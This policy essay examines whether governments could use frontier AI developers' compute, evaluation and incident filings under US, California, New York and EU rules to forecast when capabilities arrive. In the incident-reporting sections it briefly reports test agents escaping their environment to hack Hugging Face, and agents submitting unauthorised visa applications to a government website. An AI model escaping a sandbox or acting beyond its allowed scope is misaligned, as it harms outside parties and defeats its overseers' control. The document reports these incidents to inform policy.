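# Using AI developers' reports to forecast when new AI capabilities will arrive

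## What a government would forecast, and from what data

Forecasting AI capabilities from developers' reports means using what AI companies tell governments about their models to estimate when AI systems will first be able to do a particular thing. So far it is mostly a proposal. Several governments already require reports from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, though each law defines the category differently. The reports cover matters such as computing power, test results, the use of models inside the company, and accidents. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly to monitor the risks of individual models. It is a separate question whether the same documents, collected from many companies over several years, could also help estimate when an important capability will arrive. Here, a *filing* is any report a developer gives a government, whether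 required or voluntary, and *pooled filings* are filings from several developers combined into one series or estimate.

The question matters most for policies that take a long time to build. Suppose a government wants a retraining and wage-support scheme running before AI systems can do several weeks of office work without supervision, and suppose the scheme needs two years of legislation, hiring and software. If the capability is five years away, ministers can run a pilot first and drop the idea if it disappoints. If it is one year away, the full scheme will come too late whatever they do, and they would do better to extend benefits that already exist. Real policies have this shape. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the US research organisation RAND, would let most labour policy follow measured job losses.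 They make an exception for unemployment insurance, retraining capacity and portable benefits, which take years of legislative and administrative work. (Language models drafted most of the study's text and the researchers checked it; its policy conclusions are judgments, not measurements.)

A better forecast of when powerful AI will arrive helps with policies that make sense under one date and not under another. Many decisions don't depend on the date, including, according to Sarma and colleagues, whether to build government technical expertise and the capacity to test AI systems, since both are worth having whether powerful AI comes in 2030 or 2050.

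A forecast also needs an event that somebody could later check. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Full automation requires employers to have put the machines to work, and the wording of the questions also affects the answers. The two events sound alike, but their median dates are 69 years apart, which is reason enough to forecast a narrower event, such as an AI system completing a software project that takes several weeks on its own.

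### Judging a model and reading a trend

A government can use a filing to judge whether the model it describes is safe to release, whether it needs tighter security, and whether the company followed its own rules. It can also compare the filing with earlier ones and with other companies' filings to see how fast the figures are changing. Judging a model requires detail about one system, while estimating a trend requires many measurements of the same quantity, made in the same way. A trend estimate can tolerate a good deal of error in any single filing. If every company overstated a figure by half in every filing, the growth rate would still be correct.

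OpenAI published ratings of its models on a four-step scale (low, medium, high, critical) for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In August 2024, it rated GPT-4o low on cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. About half a year later, it rated Deep Research, its web-research agent, medium on all three. Both ratings led to the same decision, because OpenAI's rules at the time allowed release at medium or below. But together they look like a rising trend, and *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) argues that if the trend continues, AI systems will soon pose threats on a par with those from nuclear power and aviation.

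That may be right, but two ratings are not enough to support it. The steps on the scale are not equal, so nobody can tell from them how long moving from medium to high should take. The two products also differ, since one is a general chat model and the other is an agent that browses the web, and a more thorough test can raise a rating when the technology has not changed. Pooled filings could in principle supply a dozen ratings from several companies, with the underlying test scores attached, which would support a much stronger inference.

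### Warning, lead time and error

The ministers in the example need *strategic warning*, meaning notice that a major development is approaching, early enough to change plans. This differs from an alert about a single event, such as last night's break-in at a data centre. The term comes from intelligence work. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) asks how AI tools could help analysts foresee wars and coups, and describes the analysts' goal as giving policymakers as much time as possible to prepare a response. It identifies two main obstacles. Reliable data on rare events is scarce, and much depends on individual leaders who may act on impulse. AI development looks somewhat easier to forecast in both respects, since companies constantly measure their inputs and test scores, and a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars is hard to start on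 impulse. It is harder in another respect, because the capability in question has never arrived before, so nobody can count how often a given sign preceded it.

Analysts work from *indicators*, observable quantities chosen in advance because a change in them makes the forecast event more or less likely. Choosing them in advance guards against hindsight, when almost anything looks like a sign. Sarma and colleagues propose indicators that include the cost of training runs, scores on tests that reward reasoning over memory, and the extent of *AI research automation*, the use of AI systems to do AI research and development. They argue that officials should revisit any plan that assumes a distant date if AI systems come to automate more than half of AI research. But they advise against tying indicators to automatic responses. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and maxed out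 tests that their designers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

*Lead time* is the time between when a government can interpret a warning and when the capability arrives. For example, a developer might notice a jump in January and file a quarterly summary in April, which officials finish analysing in June. If the capability arrives in December of the following year, the company had 23 months' notice and the government had 18. A scheme that takes two years to set up would open six months after the capability arrives if work began in June, and one month after if it had begun in January.

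A government can fail by warning of an event that never happens or by missing one that does. Lowering its threshold for a warning will catch more events but also produce more false alarms. Sarma and colleagues observe that the harm from a missed warning is vivid and easy to attribute, while the harm from preparing too soon is diffuse: rules that favour large incumbents, money taken from present problems, and research that never starts. The hard part is agreeing on how much worse a missed warning is than a false alarm. If it is nine times worse, preparing is worthwhile once the probability of the event passes one in ten.

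*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments should act now because no reliable indicators precede the "point of no return" after which they can no longer restrain AI development. The argument is persuasive for that threshold, which depends on how far untracked chips have spread, how cheap training has become, and whether anyone has built a dangerous model whose deletion other states could never verify. Nobody knows how to measure where the threshold lies. The argument is weaker against forecasting a narrower event that testers can define beforehand and watch systems approach gradually. Barnett himself wants governments to require reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, so that they know when to step in.

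### The quantities in question

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Forecasters track it because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, initially set its main reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, 2024).

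Compute alone understates progress, because methods improve as well. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. *Effective compute* multiplies training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. If a developer uses four times the operations with methods three times as efficient, effective compute rises twelvefold. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly efficiency gain ranging from 3 to 60 times, though some of that spread probably comes from measuring different things. At the top of the range, the same fourfold rise in operations would be a 240-fold rise in effective compute. Developers know their own efficiency gains far better than outsiders do, so filings that report those gains might narrow a forecast.

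An *evaluation* is a standard test of what a model can do, such as a set of exam questions or programming tasks. Its scores are useful for tracking progress only while better models still score higher. Sarma and colleagues find that leading tests often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score near the maximum and the test no longer measures further progress.

A *time horizon* avoids some of these problems because it measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. At that rate, a model with a time horizon of four hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The scale has no upper limit, but testers must keep building longer tasks as models improve.

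*Doubling time* is the time a growing quantity takes to double. Sarma and colleagues draw partly on a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, that the training compute of frontier models grows by a factor of four to five each year. A quantity that quadruples in a year doubles twice, so its doubling time is six months. At fivefold growth, the doubling time is a little over five months.

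### What outsiders cannot see

Much of this data is already public. Companies publish test scores, independent groups test released models, and Epoch AI estimates compute. A government could build a forecast from this material without using the reports that developers file.

The main reason to doubt that this is enough is *internal deployment*, a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before any release. A product on the market generates user reports, press coverage, tests by researchers and attention from competitors. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model in internal use generates none of these, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose. They add that internal use precedes and feeds into public products. A company that uses its best model for AI research affects when the next one arrives, and outsiders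 can't see this happening.

It is hard to say how long before release developers know what a new model can do. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work before releasing GPT-4 (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*). *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, with later updates), a legal analysis, suggests that OpenAI put GPT-5.5 to work in-house ahead of its launch, and that Anthropic did the same with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but it doesn't give dates for that use. If the typical gap is about six months, seeing test results early would give a government about six months' extra warning, which would help a two-year scheme but not transform it.

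The gap between internal and public models could widen. Field and colleagues interviewed AI researchers about models able to do AI research. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep such models internal, and only a fifth expected public release. These are guesses from a small group, and some participants saw pressure the other way from the need for revenue, leaks and a culture of boasting. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) similarly argues that companies may have strategic reasons to keep their best systems in-house for as long as those systems are in use. If they did, public test results would no longer track the frontier at all.

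Outsiders can estimate training compute well when a developer publishes the details of a training run, but developers of closed models often do not. OpenAI gave no compute figure in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Without such details, outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence, but a developer could report the figure directly in a filing.

### The proposals of 2021 and 2024

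The idea that governments should follow AI over time is older than the reporting laws. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to show changes. For example, in 2018 the Gender Shades project audited several commercial facial recognition systems once and found that they worked less well for some genders and skin types, and a year later the US standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred systems. Whittlestone and Clark wanted a continuous stream of such results. They also argued that, for language models, the amount of compute tracks the potential for benefit and harm, so a government that knows who is using a lot of it has early warning of who is likely to build highly capable systems.

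Whittlestone and Clark proposed using almost entirely open data: research papers, public tests, and products that any customer could buy. In a footnote they rule out privileged access to company information, although elsewhere they allow that some security monitoring might involve confidential exchanges with industry. They also worried that a measuring body might be poorly connected to the officials who make decisions and produce information that no policy needs, and a forecasting office could fail in the same way.

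The 2024 proposals sought developers' private information. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a process modeled on how security researchers report software flaws. A finder, such as a company's own test team, discovers that a model has a dangerous ability and reports it to a coordinator in government. The coordinator sorts the report and passes it to defenders, the agencies and firms able to respond. In the paper's hypothetical scenario, a developer finds midway through training that a model can break into critical infrastructure. The government and the company use the model to find and patch the weak points, and when a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attack has little effect.

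The year gained in that story is real lead time, but it begins when one company already has the capability and ends when an adversary catches up. The ministers with the retraining scheme need to know before anyone has it. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a short memo on the same plan, describes the system as a "fire alarm" suited to sudden jumps in capability. An office of 15 people with an annual budget of $8 million would run it and handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, most of them at first from five to ten companies. Continuous monitoring of gradual improvement could follow if the evidence of danger grew.

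Kolt and colleagues' proposal comes closer to giving forecasters the data they need. Developers would report the compute and methods behind current and upcoming training runs, along with usage trends and statistics, and would share this commercially sensitive information only with governments. Notice of a planned run could give governments months more warning than early test results alone. Kolt and colleagues mention better responses to trends in AI development as one benefit, but their stated goals are awareness of risks, safer practice in industry, and visibility for regulators.

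The 2024 proposals included the private company data missing from the 2021 proposal, but little of its time series. Sarma and colleagues would combine the two for AI research automation, the indicator they consider most relevant to rapid gains. They ask developers to track it in standard formats that could later support sharing, but they expect companies to be reluctant because none wants to be the first to share such figures. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds no standard procedure even for reporting on models in internal use.

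### When a filing improves a forecast

Filings help date a capability only if they change the forecast beyond what public data already shows, and do so soon enough. For the two-year scheme, if pooled filings move the likely arrival from "three to seven years" to "three to six", ministers will do what they already planned. To change their plans, the estimate has to cross the two-year mark or come near it. Officials also need to be able to read the result at least two years before the capability arrives, or at least early enough for a smaller version of the scheme.

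A government that has just obtained confidential figures from developers will tend to credit them with whatever it then believes, so it can easily skip the comparison with public data. A fair check is to write down the best forecast from public sources first, then add the developers' filings and see how far the date moves. If the date doesn't change, the government could have made the forecast without the filings, though they may still be valuable for judging individual models.

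## What developers must report, and what governments have done with the reports

To forecast from companies' filings, a forecaster needs the law to require comparable figures at regular intervals, ideally covering plans as well as past activity. The forecaster also needs permission to read and use the filings, since reporting laws often limit which officials may see them and what they may do with them.

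A 2024 US proposal came closest to meeting these needs, but it never took effect. The California and EU laws now in force, and the New York law that starts in January 2027, mostly require developers to describe risks and report accidents. The EU also has a voluntary code that, unusually, requires companies that sign it to estimate when their models will reach the next level of danger.

### The US survey and proposed rule of 2024

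President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified on 26 January 2024. In September 2024 the bureau proposed making the reporting regular, in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

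The proposed rule would have required a company to file a notice if it carried out a training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or planned one within six months. Anyone who acquired or built a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second would also have had to file. The Bureau thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded these thresholds at the time. It also noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold for models, so the first notices about models would have mostly concerned planned training runs.

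Notices were to be due every quarter, on the 15th of January, April, July and October, and each had to list activities planned for the following six months. A company planning to start a large training run on 1 October would have had to report it by 15 April, five and a half months ahead. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, according to the policy paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). With a run that long, the government would have known about the model at least eight months before it existed. But a company that decided on 20 April to start a run in May could have waited until 15 July to report it, when training would have been well under way.

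Even eight months is far short of the two years that the retraining scheme needs. The notices would have become more useful for forecasting as they accumulated. After three years, officials would have had twelve from each company that filed regularly, enough to see whether companies were planning large runs more often and whether the runs were getting bigger.

Officials could also have used the cluster reports to track computing capacity over time. Biden's order required owners to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a million seconds, or under twelve days. Real training runs achieve only part of that maximum, but the reported computing power would still have given officials a rough idea of the largest run a company could attempt in the coming months.

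The notice was only an email naming the activity. The Bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover topics including current and planned training, the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The Bureau could add other topics. It could have asked every company about its training compute or its use of AI in research, but the proposed rule did not say whether the wording would stay the same each quarter. If the wording changed, nobody could have compared one quarter's answers with the next.

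The Bureau of Industry and Security relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information for studies of whole industries. This made the rule better suited to pooling developers' answers than most later laws. The Act bars officials from publishing the answers unless the President determines that withholding them would harm the national defence. In the Bureau's 2024 press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, Thea Kendler, then an assistant secretary, said "we are developing a system to identify capabilities emerging at the frontier". But the rule's stated uses mostly concerned the present. Officials wanted to know whether defence suppliers could get good models, whether those models were reliable and secure, and whether adversaries could misuse them. The rule did not provide for estimating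 when new capabilities would arrive.

The Bureau invited comments until 11 October 2024. It asked in particular whether developers should report quarterly, how it should store the sensitive information they sent, and whether the thresholds were right. It had issued no final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the proposal. The legal power came from the Defense Production Act, so a later administration could send out a similar survey as long as Congress keeps that Act in force. The answers to the 2024 survey are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone in government used them to identify a trend.

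### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest requirements apply to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. They must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company gives the office in writing.

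A forecaster may learn little about capabilities from these summaries, even though they are regular and concern internal use. Each company describes its own assessment of one kind of danger in its own words, and the Act does not require the summary to include any specific quantity. For example, a company could report in much the same words for four quarters in a row that its internal coding agents could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, while those agents went from fixing small bugs to running experiments on their own.

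The Act also requires the Office to let only staff with a specific need to know see the quarterly summaries, and the state's public records law does not apply to the summaries. The Act lets the state pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. It gives no such permission for the summaries, so a forecasting office in Washington could not count on receiving them.

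In California, frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information on the incidents it has reviewed. These reports will be less useful for forecasting because, in most cases, an incident meets the definition only if somebody was hurt.

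In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. The incident showed that AI agents could break into a real company without human direction, which is important for forecasters to know. A yearly count of incidents that meet California's threshold could stay near zero while agents became much more capable.

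Anonymity is also difficult with so few companies. If only two report incidents in a given year, each can subtract its own from the total to find the other's. The Office may therefore have to leave out the details that would make the report useful.

The Office still has decisions to make about how it applies the law. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. The Office could usefully adopt a standard form for the quarterly summaries. Even without new legislation, it could invite companies to answer the same few questions each time, although they could decline.

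New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. The National Law Review's compliance guide, *New York RAISE Act*, lists the main duties. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases. Large ones must also register with the state's Department of Financial Services and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The department currently wants these summaries every quarter. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law, she said a new office in the department would issue annual reports. Financial regulators routinely receive standard figures from the firms they supervise, so New York may find it easier than California to ask for numbers.

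California and New York both make companies calculate training compute, the figure that forecasters have used most. A New York developer must add up the compute from a model's original training and from its own later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to find out whether the law covers the developer. But the duties in the guide do not include filing the total. California also requires a public report with each new model, covering matters such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but the report does not have to include training compute. The states could track compute over time with little extra work by asking companies for a number they already have.

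Illinois has gone further in checking compliance. Its law, SB 315, requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Audits could make filings more trustworthy, but auditors checking compliance have no reason to collect figures that the law does not require.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, roughly a danger large enough to affect the whole EU, once its training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission asks companies to estimate a model's compute before starting the main training run. In principle, the notice should therefore arrive around the start of training, several months before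 the model goes on sale.

The Act also requires companies to document their general-purpose models, including the compute and time used in training. Of the laws in force, it comes closest to giving governments a figure for training compute. But companies have to hand over the documents only when the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, asks for them. The Office would have a time series of training compute only if it asked every company routinely. Its powers to demand information and to fine companies that refuse began to apply on 2 August 2026.

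These powers are limited to certain purposes. The Commission may request the documents, or further information it needs to assess whether a company complies with the Act. Officials must request only data strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers, and must protect trade secrets. Under that wording, a request made only to improve an estimate of when AI will automate office work would be hard to justify. Studying industry trends with documents the Office has already obtained for a compliance check seems easier to defend, though a company's lawyers might object.

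The Act's incident rules applied in practice to the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI reported to EU authorities, according to GovAI. But the rules do not require an independent investigation, so the authorities may not have learned how capable the agents were or how quickly their capabilities were changing.

### A filed forecast in the EU Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

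That chapter requires each signatory to write a safety framework that sorts dangers into risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the company's models have reached. The company must estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on forecasts and surveys that companies produce together. The company must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

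Companies file this forecast with a regulator. It comes from the people with the most information, and someone can check it later. If the Code had applied to OpenAI in August 2024, when the company rated GPT-4o low on cybersecurity risk, OpenAI would have had to estimate when it would first have a model rated medium. The first was Deep Research, about half a year later, and the AI Office could have compared that date with the estimate. Signatories must give the Office their unredacted frameworks and reassess them at least once a year, so over time it should see how each company's estimate changes. The public gets at most a summarised version.

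The estimates would be difficult to combine. Each company defines its own tiers, so two companies that both expect to reach their next tier in 2028 may be describing very different models. Each company also runs most of the tests that decide whether it has reached a tier. A higher tier usually requires more expensive safeguards, which gives the company a reason to forecast a late date, while the wish to impress investors gives it a reason to forecast an early one. If five companies all rely on the same survey of experts, their filings contain little more information than a single filing would.

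The tiers also cover dangers that regulators worry about, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. The ministers with the retraining scheme would learn little from the tiers about office work. They might learn more from a tier for loss of control, because the Code counts the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that can create risk. But a company can comply with the Code without estimating when that ability will arrive.

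### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Who files | Quantities it names | How often | Are plans included? | Who may see it, and pooling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Commerce survey, 2024 | Companies that the Bureau identified | Training activities, security measures and red-team results, with no standard figure | Once | Yes | Confidential, but government may use it for industry studies |
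| US Commerce proposed rule, 2024 (never in force) | Anyone with a training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations or a cluster above 10<sup>20</sup> per second | Cluster computing power; other figures if the Bureau asked | Quarterly | Yes, six months ahead | Same as the survey |
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; internal-use summaries only if revenue exceeds $500 million | None | Summaries quarterly by default; incidents within 15 days | No | Need-to-know staff for summaries; pooled incident report yearly from 2027 |
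| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same thresholds as California | None | Summaries quarterly; incidents within 72 or 24 hours | No | Department of Financial Services, whose new office is to report yearly |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models; notices above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Training compute and training time | One notice per model; documents on request | Partly, once a company knows it will cross the threshold | The Commission, for assessing risk and compliance |
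| EU Code of Practice, since 2025 | Companies that sign | Estimated date of exceeding the current risk tier | With each framework, reassessed at least yearly | Yes | AI Office, with a summary for the public; companies may prepare estimates jointly |

Chan and colleagues, citing the California and New York laws and the EU Code, find that mandatory reporting rules either do not adequately cover the use of AI for research inside companies or do not specify the indicators to report. The table largely supports this finding. The two state laws cover internal use but do not specify indicators. The EU Act does specify them, but how far it applies to models that a company uses only internally is open to legal argument.

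The Code fits the finding less well. It requires a specific quantity (a date), and its frameworks must take account of models a company is developing or using. But the date refers to a tier the company has defined and does not directly measure how much research AI systems are doing. The proposed Commerce rule, which Chan and colleagues do not discuss, covered large training runs whether or not the company meant to release the model. The Bureau could have used its power to add topics to ask about research use, but it was not required to.

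Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report standard indicators. Some indicators, such as the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and the pace of gains in algorithmic efficiency, would help officials notice that AI progress is speeding up. To help estimate whether a runaway acceleration is likely at all, companies would also report how they divide research spending among human staff, computing for experiments, and computing to run AI systems that do research.

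The split matters for estimating what Chan and colleagues call the returns to research effort. This quantity measures whether, once AI systems do all the research, better AI adds enough research labour to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress keeps accelerating if the value is above one and fades if it is below one. They report estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from historical data on three areas of AI research, with large uncertainty. Better estimates need the spending figures, which companies mostly keep to themselves. A government trying to forecast when much more powerful AI will arrive would have good reason to request these figures, but none of the rules in the table requires companies to report them.

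Chan and colleagues would apply the strongest reporting and auditing duties to companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or exceed a set level of that ability. Existing laws select companies by compute and revenue instead, and compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic are among the co-authors, so at least some senior people at the companies that would have to file reports support the idea. Clark also co-wrote the 2021 proposal that relied almost entirely on public data.

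### The US government's focus on incidents in late 2026

Federal proposals for mandatory audits, incident reports and tests before release had not become law by late November 2026, according to Tam. The executive branch was using voluntary agreements and early access to models. An executive order in June 2026 asked for early access to AI models for oversight, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Early access could give the government test results before release, even if companies file no reports, as long as its testers run the same tests on each company's models and keep the scores.

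On 4 October President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy, according to MeriTalk (2026), a government technology news site. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force, which has 120 days to make recommendations, until about the start of February 2027. Clayton's public remarks have been mostly about incidents. He said on 17 October that a central priority was how companies report them and how government and industry respond, and that the force was considering making such reports mandatory. The choice of Clayton might also suggest an interest in forecasts, since strategic warning is a large part of an intelligence chief's job.

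In his example, Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing. Clayton said the government immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems. That is a sensible response to an alert, and a report designed to support that response would describe what happened and whom it affected. A forecaster would also want to know how often the agents attempted such actions and how many agents were running.

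Press reports say the task force's charter asks whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. Its report to the president is also to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The reported topics do not include estimating when capabilities will arrive, although the White House had not released detailed information about the force. Clayton has pointed to the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission as models of risk management. American banks file standard quarterly figures with their regulators, who combine them into industry totals. If Clayton had AI companies do the same, the figures would be much more useful to forecasters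 than incident reports.

In September, leading AI companies signed a separate voluntary agreement, the White House Accord, on their internal controls. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the signatories would hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments could produce useful records, but the announced milestones do not include sending figures to the government.

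### Bills in Congress

Much of the proposed federal legislation would also require incident reports. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would require companies to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. It applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face breach, disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, would probably not have counted because it began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would send major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would also have to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours.

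An older proposal, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would give officials far more material. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes how developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data, model weights and architectural details on request. Government scientists could then measure efficiency gains themselves, but to establish a trend they would need similar material for every important model and staff able to analyse it.

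The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026, had the most explicit mandate of any proposal to track AI over time. It would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, $100 million a year for three years and included monitoring AI progress among its tasks. FedScoop reported that the draft also directed the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics to add questions about AI use to their surveys. The answers would help a labour ministry more than most safety filings would. The sponsors later split the draft into eleven bills and put the safety rules for frontier models in a separate FRONTIER Act, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). As introduced, that bill would require companies to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents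 and submit to independent review.

By early December the FRONTIER Act had been revised and had two competitors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills, all of which would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Each application would give the government a dated account of a new model before its public release, though the company might already have been using the model internally for a long time. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

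The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Compared with any rule now in force, this would more directly address the blind spot that Chan and colleagues identify. The draft would also let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them.

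That power would matter for forecasting even if CAISI never used it to slow companies down. To enforce a limit on capability growth, officials would have to choose a measure, apply it the same way to successive models, and agree with companies on a starting point, which would produce a time series. Limits on inputs would similarly require regular figures for compute or research spending. A strict limit would complicate forecasts, though, because growth would follow the permitted rate and the series would partly reflect the regulator's decision.

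The bills have better prospects than before the November elections, which gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new members arrive in January will have to be reintroduced. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed, according to Hashim and colleagues, who consider the delay the Act's biggest problem. If Congress passed it in March 2027, regular testing and measurement would begin around September 2028. Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations in which AI systems can carry out months-long AI research projects by the middle of that year. If those are right, developers would start filing reports only after AI systems had gained the capability that the reports were most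 needed to forecast.

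## How reports could be turned into a forecast

If a government received regular, comparable figures from every frontier developer, its forecasting office would still have to turn them into a forecast such as "a 60 percent chance within two years". It would define the capability, choose indicators in advance, put the companies' figures on a common scale and fit a trend to them. It would then extend the trend to the level at which it expects the capability to appear, and give a range of dates. It would revise the estimate as new filings arrived, and keep a dated record so that somebody could score the forecast later. The statistics are fairly simple, but it is harder to settle the definitions and judge what the figures leave unknown.

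### Defining the event and choosing indicators

A usable definition of a capability specifies the task, the success rate and the tester. "AI can do office work" is too vague for anyone to check later. The ministers with the retraining scheme might define the capability as an AI system completing, without help, at least half of a set of software projects that each take a skilled person three weeks and that an independent tester has kept secret from the companies.

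Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting milestones six to 24 months away, because nobody can check a forecaster's accuracy on a distant event that has never happened. The office could forecast when AI will be able to complete one-day projects, then one-week projects, then three-week ones, and learn from its errors. Sarma and colleagues also warn that AI abilities are uneven. A system that beats people in 80 percent of fields might be close to matching them everywhere or very far from it, depending on which fields remain. Ministers who care about accounting as well as programming would need a separate milestone for accounting.

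Intelligence agencies have a standard method for choosing indicators. Analysts write down competing hypotheses, list the events they would expect under each, check the lists regularly, and favour the hypothesis whose signs are appearing. *Indicators or Signposts of Change*, a short guide to the technique, recommends it partly because it can make disagreements less personal, since analysts argue more about whether an agreed sign has appeared and less about whose judgment is better.

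One way to draw up the lists is to work backward from the event. *Combating Surprise*, an article on the CIA's website by someone who has worked in US intelligence, proposes setting out the steps or conditions that would have to come first. An AI system will probably finish three-day projects before it can finish three-week ones. Before then, developers will probably also leave AI agents running for days without supervision, and their own engineers will probably hand whole projects to AI before customers do. A company could report each of these steps.

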